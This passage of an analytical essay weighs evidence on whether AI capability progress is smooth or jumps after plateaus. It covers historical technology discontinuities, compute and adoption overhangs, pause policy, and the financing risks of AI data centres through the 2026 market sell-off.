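| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of some of these jumps depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Other jumps mattered less than one would expect from their size. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

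About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts treats this as a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain one, and a random sample would probably contain fewer. The bound is loose because the sample is small and covers an uneven mix of subjects, much of the data is unreliable, and the researchers may have missed jumps in trends they followed for only part of their history.

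The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. That rate is reassuring for a slow technology. For a fast one, it may be more useful to look at the share of progress that came from such jumps, which was about 14% in the average trend. The two AI trends in the sample were smooth. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead of its trend either.

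The study also includes only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. At the present rate, ten years of AI progress would be 140 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost three times the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. A three-year jump could upset a government's plans but would be too small for AI Impacts to record. The study is therefore good evidence against jumps of a century but of little use for judging the chance of jumps of two or three years, which matter more for policy.

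Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in pace. Fifteen of the trends sharply changed their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the ceramic superconductors appeared, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. The Egyptians soon built higher than the Pyramid of Djoser, but then nobody beat their tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

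### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues argued that AI progress is approximately continuous, meaning that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. They did not claim that it rises smoothly over calendar time. If AI automated research, capability might jump within months, but it would still rise smoothly relative to research effort, which would have jumped too.

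The case for expecting smooth progress rests partly on the AI Impacts study and partly on how large research efforts work. When thousands of people try to improve something, they split into many streams of work. If the streams depend on one another, the limits of the others soon hold back a breakthrough in one. If they can replace one another, their separate ups and downs partly cancel out. Either way, overall progress is smoother than progress in the individual streams. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves fewer big ones for later.

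Shah and colleagues also cite evidence from AI itself. One group of researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Performance on single tasks is harder to predict. But when Shah and colleagues searched the literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and those steps increased computing power about tenfold or more. Many smaller leaps disappear when researchers use a finer measure, such as one that gives credit for partly correct answers. Shah and colleagues admit that this is only partly reassuring, since users care whether a task gets done, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the leap.

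Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing counterargument. A model might reach some level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities together. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, helps only models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues reply that this size is just the point where the technique overtakes the alternative, and that its average results improve smoothly with scale. They add that other technologies also have thresholds, but jumps in them are rare. Their reply is weaker for tasks that cannot be half done, because users of those tasks notice the crossing point.

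Their safety plan can tolerate some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A leap in one narrow skill is acceptable because other weaknesses will probably keep the model from completing dangerous real-world tasks. Their argument does not cover a true change of paradigm, which they say would require them to rethink the plan. This is a serious limitation here because such a change is most likely during a plateau.

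### Testing the argument against 2026

Overall capability has progressed much as Shah and colleagues expected. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed within months of a single trend line. Progress inside one company, however, was much less smooth.

OpenAI's published figures cover the pretraining loss of 13 models. Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold speed-up after February 2026, which took the yearly fall in loss from about 0.022 to about 0.156. At these rates, the loss had fallen by about 0.12 by mid-November, compared with less than 0.02 on the old trend. On this one measure, a near-plateau did end in a jump, which put the loss roughly four and a half years ahead of the old trend.

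gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described the model at the turning point, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. If that is right, the burst fits the continuity argument in one sense, because the research effort had been growing all along and only its results were late. It also exposes a weakness in the argument. Nobody outside a company can measure its research effort, so defenders of continuity can attribute almost any jump to effort that had been building up unseen. A regulator has to work in calendar time, and in calendar time this was abrupt.

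The burst was barely visible in general capability. In November the best models were about five months ahead of their trend, while OpenAI's pretraining was four and a half years ahead of its own. Reinforcement learning had kept capability rising while pretraining hardly improved, as expected if one line of research can substitute for another. If both had stalled at the same time, the plateau and its end would have been far more visible.

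Mathematics is a harder test. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October the company released hundreds of AI-generated results, and its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that fluids can reach infinite speeds with no outside force, and AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

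Counting the famous problems that models have solved makes their progress look more sudden than it was, as any single hard test does. The count stays at zero until models pass the best humans, but models had been getting better at mathematics for years before they solved any, so their underlying skill had not plateaued.

The effects were nevertheless abrupt. In a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, October 2026). Shah and colleagues expected AI's other weaknesses to limit the effects of a leap in one skill. Those weaknesses matter little in mathematics, because most of the job is producing a correct proof, which a computer can check. Software security has some of the same features,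 while medicine and construction have far fewer.

### Acceleration and a jump after a plateau

An acceleration can raise AI capability as much as a jump does. Suppose the best score is 174 and has been rising by 14 points a year. If the pace doubles, the score reaches 230 after two years, two years ahead of the old trend. The score could also stay at 174 for two years until a single new model scores 230. With the acceleration, each new record would arrive a little earlier than expected, giving governments two years of warning, whereas before the jump they would see two years of apparent evidence that AI had stopped improving.

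The events of 2026 mostly resemble the first path. Pretraining at OpenAI comes closest to the second, but it was one component of progress at one company. No general measure of AI capability has yet shown a long plateau followed by a large jump.

A jump and a change of pace can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models on the company's in-house capability index. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change of pace, but dprkay found that the points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Only later models can show which description is better. Between November 2025 and March 2026, a new record-holder appeared every three to eight weeks, so waiting for three more results before deciding would have taken three or four months.

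## How resources built up during a plateau enlarge the jump

Leicht expects an overhang partly because many industries besides AI would keep driving growth in the supply of chips, energy and trained people during a plateau. In Leicht's hypothetical example, today's language models first appear when computing is 100 times as cost-efficient, so companies can scale them up much faster and legislators have much less time to respond. Leicht also argues that if people and businesses keep adopting AI during the plateau, a new system will have users from its first day, and its early faults will do more harm.

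### How much computing a plateau could add

A simple model shows how long a hundredfold gain would take:

growth in usable compute = (1 + yearly improvement)^years × growth in spending

If spending stays flat and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the same budget buys 3.7 times as much after five years (1.3^5), and Leicht's hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. If better algorithms also count, and the two together bring a threefold gain each year, that increase takes about four years. The size of the overhang therefore depends on which improvements continue during the plateau.

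Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the computing a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the same money buys 7.3 times as much computing after five years. The rate also fits a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. But the gains come in steps. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Over an 18-month plateau, the computing a fixed budget buys could therefore grow by 9% or nearly triple, depending on where the plateau fell in that cycle.

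The rate for algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data together cut the computing needed for a given result tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. This lower figure suits a plateau better because companies would probably have stopped scaling up.

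Frozen budgets might slow progress in algorithms even more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that this progress depends on growth in the computing available for researchers' experiments. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With frozen budgets, only the 49% annual growth from cheaper chips would remain, so training compute would take four times as long to grow by any given multiple. If experimental computing slowed equally, algorithms would need four years to make the 3.5-fold gain that Whitfill and colleagues estimate now takes one. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could find better algorithms without more chips.

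With constant spending, these assumptions give very different overhangs:

| What improves during the plateau | Gain per year | Gain after five years | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, illustrative rate | 1.3× | 3.7× | 18 |
| Chips, measured rate | 1.49× | 7.3× | 12 |
| Measured chips, and algorithms slowed by frozen budgets | 2.0× | 35× | 6.5 |
| Measured chips, and algorithms at 1.6× | 2.4× | 77× | 5.3 |
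| Chips and algorithms, illustrative rate | 3× | 243× | 4.2 |

The estimates in the lower rows may be too high, because some refinements to an exhausted method will not carry over to its replacement. The row for measured chips is the most reliable, and it shows a fairly modest overhang. At the fivefold yearly growth seen since 2020, companies would reach a 7.3-fold increase in about 15 months.

New spending could add to this quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. One year of threefold growth after a five-year plateau would turn the 7.3 into 22. But construction takes longer than raising money. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that larger expansions will take even longer. A truly sudden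 jump would therefore have to rely mostly on chips already installed, which companies could move from serving customers to training.

Installed chips can also run many copies of a new model. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but probably needs only about eight to run. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies. Having that many copies would matter most if the new model could do research.

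A late discovery may also be worth more than an early one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. In small experiments, the Transformer reached the same result with about an eighth of the computing. This advantage grew with scale, and the paper extrapolates it to 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a method worth a threefold gain today might be worth a hundredfold gain if it were found later, when more computing was available. The principle is plausible, but the exact multiples are uncertain because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budgets.

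The same finding suggests that freezing budgets could prolong a plateau. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers with little computing power could overlook it.

### Users and connections already in place

Leicht notes that when chatbots were new, their weaknesses had little practical effect. Outages were not critical because nobody depended on the chatbots, and leaks mattered less because people had given them little sensitive data. Developers could therefore find faults while the stakes were low.

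Developers would have less room for mistakes when they release a new system after a plateau. Suppose the system makes a harmful error once in a million requests. At 100,000 requests a day, it would make one error every ten days, but at a billion it would make 1,000 a day, before anyone has had time to study the first. Connections to other software add to the danger. A company that has linked an AI system to its email, code and customer records can often switch to a new model by changing a setting, which gives the new model all the access the old one had.

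The World Wide Web spread in a similar way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes its rapid growth in the 1990s to the home and work computers, modems, and worldwide telephone network that already existed.

The argument about adoption needs fewer assumptions than the one about computing, because people could keep using existing AI even if nobody built a new data centre. A plateau would also give organisations time to limit what AI systems can access and to train staff to notice errors. Those precautions would help most if the new system failed in familiar ways, but Leicht warns that a new method can bring new risks and that safety techniques developed for language models may not transfer to it.

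### Image recognition in 2012

The training method for multi-layer neural networks caught on in 1986, but for the next 25 years these networks could not consistently beat rival methods. Hsu (2025) explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a Computer History Museum account, that the networks needed more data and computing power, both of which came from outside AI.

The computing power came from chips made for video games. Games and neural networks both require huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which made it easier to program its graphics chips for other work. The data came from the web. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her students collected millions of pictures and paid online workers to label them. They finished the collection, ImageNet, in 2009, and an annual contest began the next year. The best programs improved only slightly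 in the contest's first two years.

Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, then trained AlexNet on ImageNet, using a computer with two Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs) made for gaming, in his bedroom at his parents' house. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the training took five to six days. In the 2012 contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, the winning entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

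At the illustrative 30% a year, a dollar would have bought about 900 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1986. AlexNet's jump in accuracy was much smaller. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that it equalled three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. These figures are uncertain because the earlier trend is based on only two contests. Rival methods had probably benefited from cheaper computers too, which would have narrowed the gap.

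A warning had come in 2011, when a Swiss laboratory's neural network, trained on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests that used smaller datasets. Most specialists paid attention only after AlexNet, when the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks went from almost none to almost all.

### Who pays for the chips during a plateau

Gamers paid for the development of the graphics chips used to train AlexNet, so the long disappointment with neural networks did not slow their development. Today AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips, and a plateau that reduced AI companies' orders would also slow improvements in the chips.

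*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, an essay based on several hundred graphs of technological progress, found no good example of an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, initially because of the Second World War. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. Jet engines had kept improving because racing cars were a negligible part of their market, whereas AI is a large part of the market for AI chips.

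That search excluded stalls caused by a technology's own limits, which are the more likely model for an AI plateau. Two such stalls ended in rapid progress. The capacity of optical cables stopped rising until engineers made three changes at once, then caught up with its old trend. Progress in particle accelerators also sped up when physicists found new designs. But the new designs explain most of the progress in both cases, so they are weak evidence for an overhang. In the same data, large jumps followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

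How much computing power builds up during a plateau therefore depends on what caused the plateau. If models stopped improving but remained useful, customers might keep buying chips to run them. In the spring of 2026, demand was strong enough to raise rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips, according to Second Thoughts. If investors withdrew, chip orders would fall and much less computing power would build up.

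Skills could fade too. Investors can return quickly once a field revives, but engineers who have changed careers take longer to win back. Companies also learn from each increase in scale. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done a 10^27 run a year earlier. A company that skipped the smaller run might waste part of its new computing power.

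### Unused fibre and unused chips

In the 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Four years after the dot-com crash, 85% to 95% of it was still unused, according to Fortune (2025). Shares in Corning, the largest producer, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 by 2002. But the fibre remained usable, and TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* reports that large cloud companies now compete for the kind of network capacity that was worthless in 2003.

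Chips lose their value much sooner. Their useful life is usually estimated at three to five years, although high demand has recently kept older ones in service longer. After a five-year plateau, a new chip would do about seven times as much work per dollar as one bought at the start. Newer chips also tend to do more work with the same electricity, so a company short of power would have good reason to replace its old ones.

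Buildings, grid connections and power stations are more like fibre because they last for decades. A slump could leave many sites with plenty of electricity and outdated chips. Developers with a new method could skip most of the construction, but they would still have to wait for chip factories to fill their orders.

### Whether a deliberate pause would create the same overhang

Some people oppose a temporary halt to AI development because they expect a jump in capabilities when it ends. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this would happen only if the restriction ended suddenly or companies found a way round it, and AI then caught up with where it would have been without the restriction. Suppose a two-year pause began when the best models were gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With full catch-up, they would gain 28 points almost at once when the pause ended. If progress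 resumed at its old rate, there would be no jump and AI would stay two years behind. The result would probably be somewhere in between, because a pause would reduce the revenue, talent and experience that companies need to catch up.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in 2023, similarly argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and skilled staff at the same time, so companies would struggle to catch up within months. A commenter replied that a three-year pause would still allow a training run 32,000 times as large, with factors of 64 from chips, 64 from algorithms and eight from spending. The figure for chips is far too high because it assumes a fourfold improvement every year. At the measured 49% a year, three years give a factor of 3.3. If algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year and spending grows as the commenter assumed, the total is about 108. That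 is still as large as the gain in Leicht's thought experiment, although most of it comes from spending and algorithms.

Other commenters raised the better objection that a realistic pause would probably cover only the largest training runs, so people would keep using existing models and paying for chips, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. Forethought's partial answer is that a cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress if the best methods show their advantage only at large scale. By the same logic, letting computing grow while trying to suppress research would work badly, because better methods would become easier to spot.

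Governments could also restrict chips directly. One commenter on the 2023 essay favours delaying advanced chip factories, because lost time is harder to make up there than in software. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the industry's reliance on a very specific supply chain as a source of leverage, but warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power.

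Temporary bans seldom end all at once. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources. The following year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A government could also raise a limit on training runs gradually, so that companies never had a large reserve to use at once, but nobody could schedule the end of a natural plateau in this way.

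Some people once proposed developing AI as fast as possible so that no large stock of chips would be waiting for a breakthrough. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such AI safe. A pause could also delay growth in computing despite the overhang. If spending froze for five years and only chips improved, companies that used the whole overhang on the first day afterwards would recover about 15 months of growth and still be almost four years behind the old trend. The case against a pause is stronger if spending and algorithms keep growing during it, or if safety researchers learn much more from four years of gradually improving models than from four years without new ones.

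## How investors and lenders react

Investors who don't know whether AI is about to plateau or jump can lose money in two ways. Those who pay for a data centre just before a plateau may end up owning chips that nobody needs. Those who wait may have to buy in after a jump, when prices have already risen.

A simplified example shows why many of them build early. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. It will be worth $400 million if a jump comes within five years and $40 million if none does. An investor who waits loses nothing in a plateau and makes $20 million by buying in late after a jump. If p is the probability of a jump, building now has the higher expected profit when

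300p − 60(1 − p) > 20p

This holds when p is above about 18%. An investor who sees a one-in-five chance of a jump should build, even though the project has a four-in-five chance of losing $60 million. Large losses in a plateau would not prove that the decision to build was foolish.

Borrowing makes a builder more willing to go ahead. Suppose, leaving interest aside, that the builder borrows $80 million of the cost. In a plateau the builder loses $20 million and the lenders lose $40 million, so the builder now prefers to go ahead whenever p, the chance of a jump, is above about 7%. The lenders' bet is much worse, because a jump earns them only interest. If they also put p at one in five, they would need $160 million of interest on an $80 million loan to break even. Nobody lends on those terms. Lenders take part because they expect a richer company to pay them even in a plateau, usually a hyperscaler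 (a giant cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet).

*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that companies would have to rely more on debt as their investment outgrew the cash they earned. It also noted that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in the debt market. Part of that gap may exist because shareholders, unlike lenders, would profit from a sudden breakthrough.

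### Costs that continue through a plateau

An investor could try to hold on to a data centre until progress resumes. The building and its grid connection would keep much of their value, but the chips would not, and the loan payments would continue.

*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the financing of Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre for Meta in Louisiana. Hyperion's bonds yielded 6.58%. An owner who bought $100 million of chips with a ten-year loan at that rate, repaid in equal yearly instalments, would still owe about $67 million after four years. If the computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, new chips that do the same work would by then cost about $20 million. Strong demand can postpone the loss, because customers short of computing will pay well for old chips. If a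 plateau also reduced demand, the owner would have to compete with the cheaper new chips.

Contracts make it hard to cut costs. Hyperscalers have signed leases on unfinished data centres and entered "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige them to pay for what they ordered whether or not they use it. They have also given lenders residual value guarantees, which promise that an asset will still be worth a stated amount later. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of these obligations at seven large technology companies, according to Lichtenberg. None of it appears as debt in their accounts. A hyperscaler that saw a plateau coming could stop signing new leases but would still have to honour the old ones.

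In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Slok (2026) is more reassuring about the lenders. Much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which can wait 20 years for repayment and do not face sudden withdrawals as banks do. This protects against a panic in which everyone wants cash at once, but not against a bad investment. The argument also applies much better to buildings than to the chips inside them.

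Start-ups can't wait as long as pension funds can. David Cahn, an early-stage technology investor, argues in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that software companies could survive after the 2021 boom by dismissing staff, whereas AI start-ups have few employees and spend almost everything on graphics chips. They can't "hunker down" until investors return, so they must raise money at a much lower valuation or go bankrupt.

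Some invented figures show the difference:

| Yearly figures, $ million | Software start-up | AI start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of computing | 2 | 11 |
| Cost of staff | 12 | 3 |
| Result | −4 | −4 |
| Result after cutting staff costs by $5 million, or to zero | +1 | −1 |

The AI start-up loses money even with no employees, and if it bought less computing, it would have less to sell. In 404 Media's *Startups brag they spend more money on AI than human employees*, one founder said that on some days their company spent more on AI use than on salaries.

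Cahn's argument depends on the price of computing staying high. If a slump cut that price by 30%, the AI start-up in the table would lose only $0.7 million and could cover that loss by trimming its staff, provided it had not locked itself into a long contract. But in the autumn of 2026, share prices fell while computing remained scarce, so start-ups could not count on a lower price.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

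Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* traces the sell-off to early October, when several companies delayed or withdrew plans to list their shares. They included Firmus Grid, an Australian company that rents chips to AI developers; AirTrunk, a data centre operator in Singapore; and SB Energy, a power and data centre company backed by SoftBank. Investors moved their money into shares that seemed safer, first in chipmakers and then in hyperscalers, but later sold those too.

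By early November technology shares generally were falling. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, links that month's falls to worries that spending on data centres would slow after the American midterm elections. The worst week ended on 20 November. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion that week, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The index had been up by as much as 18.7% for the year in October but was now down by more than 2%, about 17% below its peak. Nvidia lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, according to 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. Prices had partly recovered by 26 November.

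Brad Conger, chief investment officer at Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that no single event was to blame. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and then returned, and Anthropic had listed its shares, but Conger thought investors had recognised that their expectations were too high. Since June, falling prices for AI use had suggested that demand was limited. Investors also began to doubt that the companies could earn enough revenue to justify their spending.

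Fund managers became more cautious about technology stocks in Bank of America's November survey, which ran from 6 to 12 November, before the worst week, and covered 169 people who together managed $461 billion. Their "net overweight" in technology (the share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark minus the share holding less) fell from 37% in October to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

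*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% of managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Asked where a credit crisis would most likely begin, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Yet only 3% predicted a recession, and the managers held just 3.6% of their assets in cash. These answers suggest that they had become less enthusiastic about AI spending but were still heavily invested in it.

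### The dispute over a bubble

Cahn argued that spending on data centres had reached unsustainable levels and that the fall in share prices was "probably just the beginning". Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, was more optimistic. He told Institutional Investor that there was no AI bubble yet and that demand for AI remained strong, since rents were rising even for old chips. Conger took a view between the two, arguing that share prices had assumed revenue that would not arrive soon, but that nothing fundamental had changed.

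The dispute is about whether customers will pay enough, and soon enough, to cover the cost of the buildings and chips. None of the three argued that AI had stopped improving. Cahn was the most emphatic that it was getting better, citing recent progress in chip design, circuit boards and battery research.

O'Brien offers good evidence against a glut in 2026, because people don't bid up the rent of machines they don't need. The evidence is weaker for the much larger number of chips on order. Some of the tenants also pay with investors' money, so part of the demand could vanish if those investors withdrew. Cahn invests in young companies that use AI, and so has an interest in seeing money move away from infrastructure. Cahn's list of impressive demonstrations also can't show how much revenue will follow.

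Claude Fable 5.2 set its capability record in the middle of the sell-off. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places the market drop and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within the same short absence from work. Many investors accepted that AI was improving and sold anyway, so this was not a false plateau.

Investment had not yet slumped, and fund managers still expected cuts in capital spending to come later. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, the day before the worst week ended.

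That study also suggests that money tends to move around within AI instead of leaving. It makes 84 year-to-year comparisons of funding for separate fields, such as self-driving cars and computer vision, and in 14 of them funding fell by more than half. Private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28% between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times as high as in 2021. The study finds only one occasion when people and money left AI together, the AI winter of the late 1980s.

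Today's boom may not follow the milder pattern. AI's share of American venture capital rose from 35% in 2021 to 83% in 2026, and frontier model companies alone raised $294 billion in 11 months. With so much of the money in AI, other fields may be too small to absorb the investors who leave it.

### How a slump would spread

Circular financing could make a slump worse. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales. If its investment also raises the AI company's valuation, the chipmaker can record a profit on any stake it already held. All this happens before any outside customer has paid. The arrangement works well if customers arrive later, because the AI company has obtained its chips sooner than it otherwise could.

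*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The funding equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue, so a large part of that revenue may depend on money from the participants themselves.

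If an AI company in such a deal ran short of money, it would cut its orders. Its supplier would then expect less revenue, and the supplier's stake in the company would lose value. The deal's debt would also look riskier, because the promised payments were supposed to repay it. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November report, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips used as loan collateral. They would therefore have to pay out on these guarantees just as their sales were falling.

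Some effects would reach companies that seem much safer. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB found that part of Alphabet's and Amazon's recent income came from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the profits of two of the companies whose payments lenders rely on.

Hidden debt would make the damage slower to appear. For example, a joint venture built Meta's Hyperion project, and because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture, the debt stayed out of Meta's accounts. More generally, data centre owners borrow against the rent that hyperscalers have promised. Under American accounting rules, a hyperscaler records a lease only when the building comes into use, so in a slump its reported debt could keep rising for years after it stopped signing leases. In the ECB's pessimistic case, the whole cost of the expansion gradually moves onto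 balance sheets, and the companies' credit ratings worsen as it does.

In October and November 2026, several institutions tried to measure these obligations:

| Institution | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Debt in 14 circular deals | About $650 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Unstarted leases, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees at seven companies | Over $3 trillion |
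| European Central Bank | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together | Over $4 trillion |

The amounts overlap and were calculated by different methods, so they can't simply be added together. They also aren't forecasts of losses, since much of the money will pay for data centres that companies use. The commitments are dangerous mainly because outsiders can't easily tell who would bear a loss. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve made this point in a November speech, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

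The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-bank firms. The largest American bank groups have more at stake, with a combined exposure of close to $1 trillion to technology firms, data centre developers, private credit and related utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

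Vamvakidis and Wu describe another route, through private credit funds that have promised to lend whenever their borrowers ask. If many borrowers asked at once in a slump, the funds would have less money for other businesses. Pension funds and insurers, which Slok regards as a source of stability, have bought more assets that are hard to sell and increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so several might have to sell at once.

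Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money could spread losses further. When prices fall, their lenders demand repayment, and they may have to sell whatever they can. Dow Jones reports that the Bank of England found some hedge funds had amplified the autumn falls by reducing their borrowing. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, such investors might also sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for countries that had nothing to do with AI.

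The autumn of 2026 was a limited test of these fears. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that the effects on other markets were small and that the British financial system was resilient. That is encouraging given how far share prices fell, but companies were still paying their rent and interest. A plateau in which customers also stopped buying would test the contracts behind those payments, which has not happened yet.

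### How investors respond to a jump

Good news about AI can also cause a sell-off. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and it lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if they could train such good models cheaply.

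R1 roughly matched a model from the month before, so it was not a great leap in capability. It surprised investors because of its cost and because of who had been able to build it. DeepSeek had already published a cost estimate in December, of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the model on which it built R1. Investors took a month to react, and then probably overreacted, since demand for chips kept growing and Nvidia's shares reached new records that summer.

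In 2026, AI progress often hurt software companies. In early February, shares in software and legal information companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude agent do office work such as reviewing contracts. Investors feared that customers would use AI agents instead of paying for specialised software.

The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that fears about heavily indebted software companies also hit the American private credit market. Some of these companies were already struggling with higher interest rates. Private credit funds lend to data centres too, so a fund with both kinds of borrower could lose money on its data centre loans in a plateau and on its software loans after a jump. Holding both kinds of loan limits the losses in either case, but the fund still doesn't share in the profits from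 a jump.

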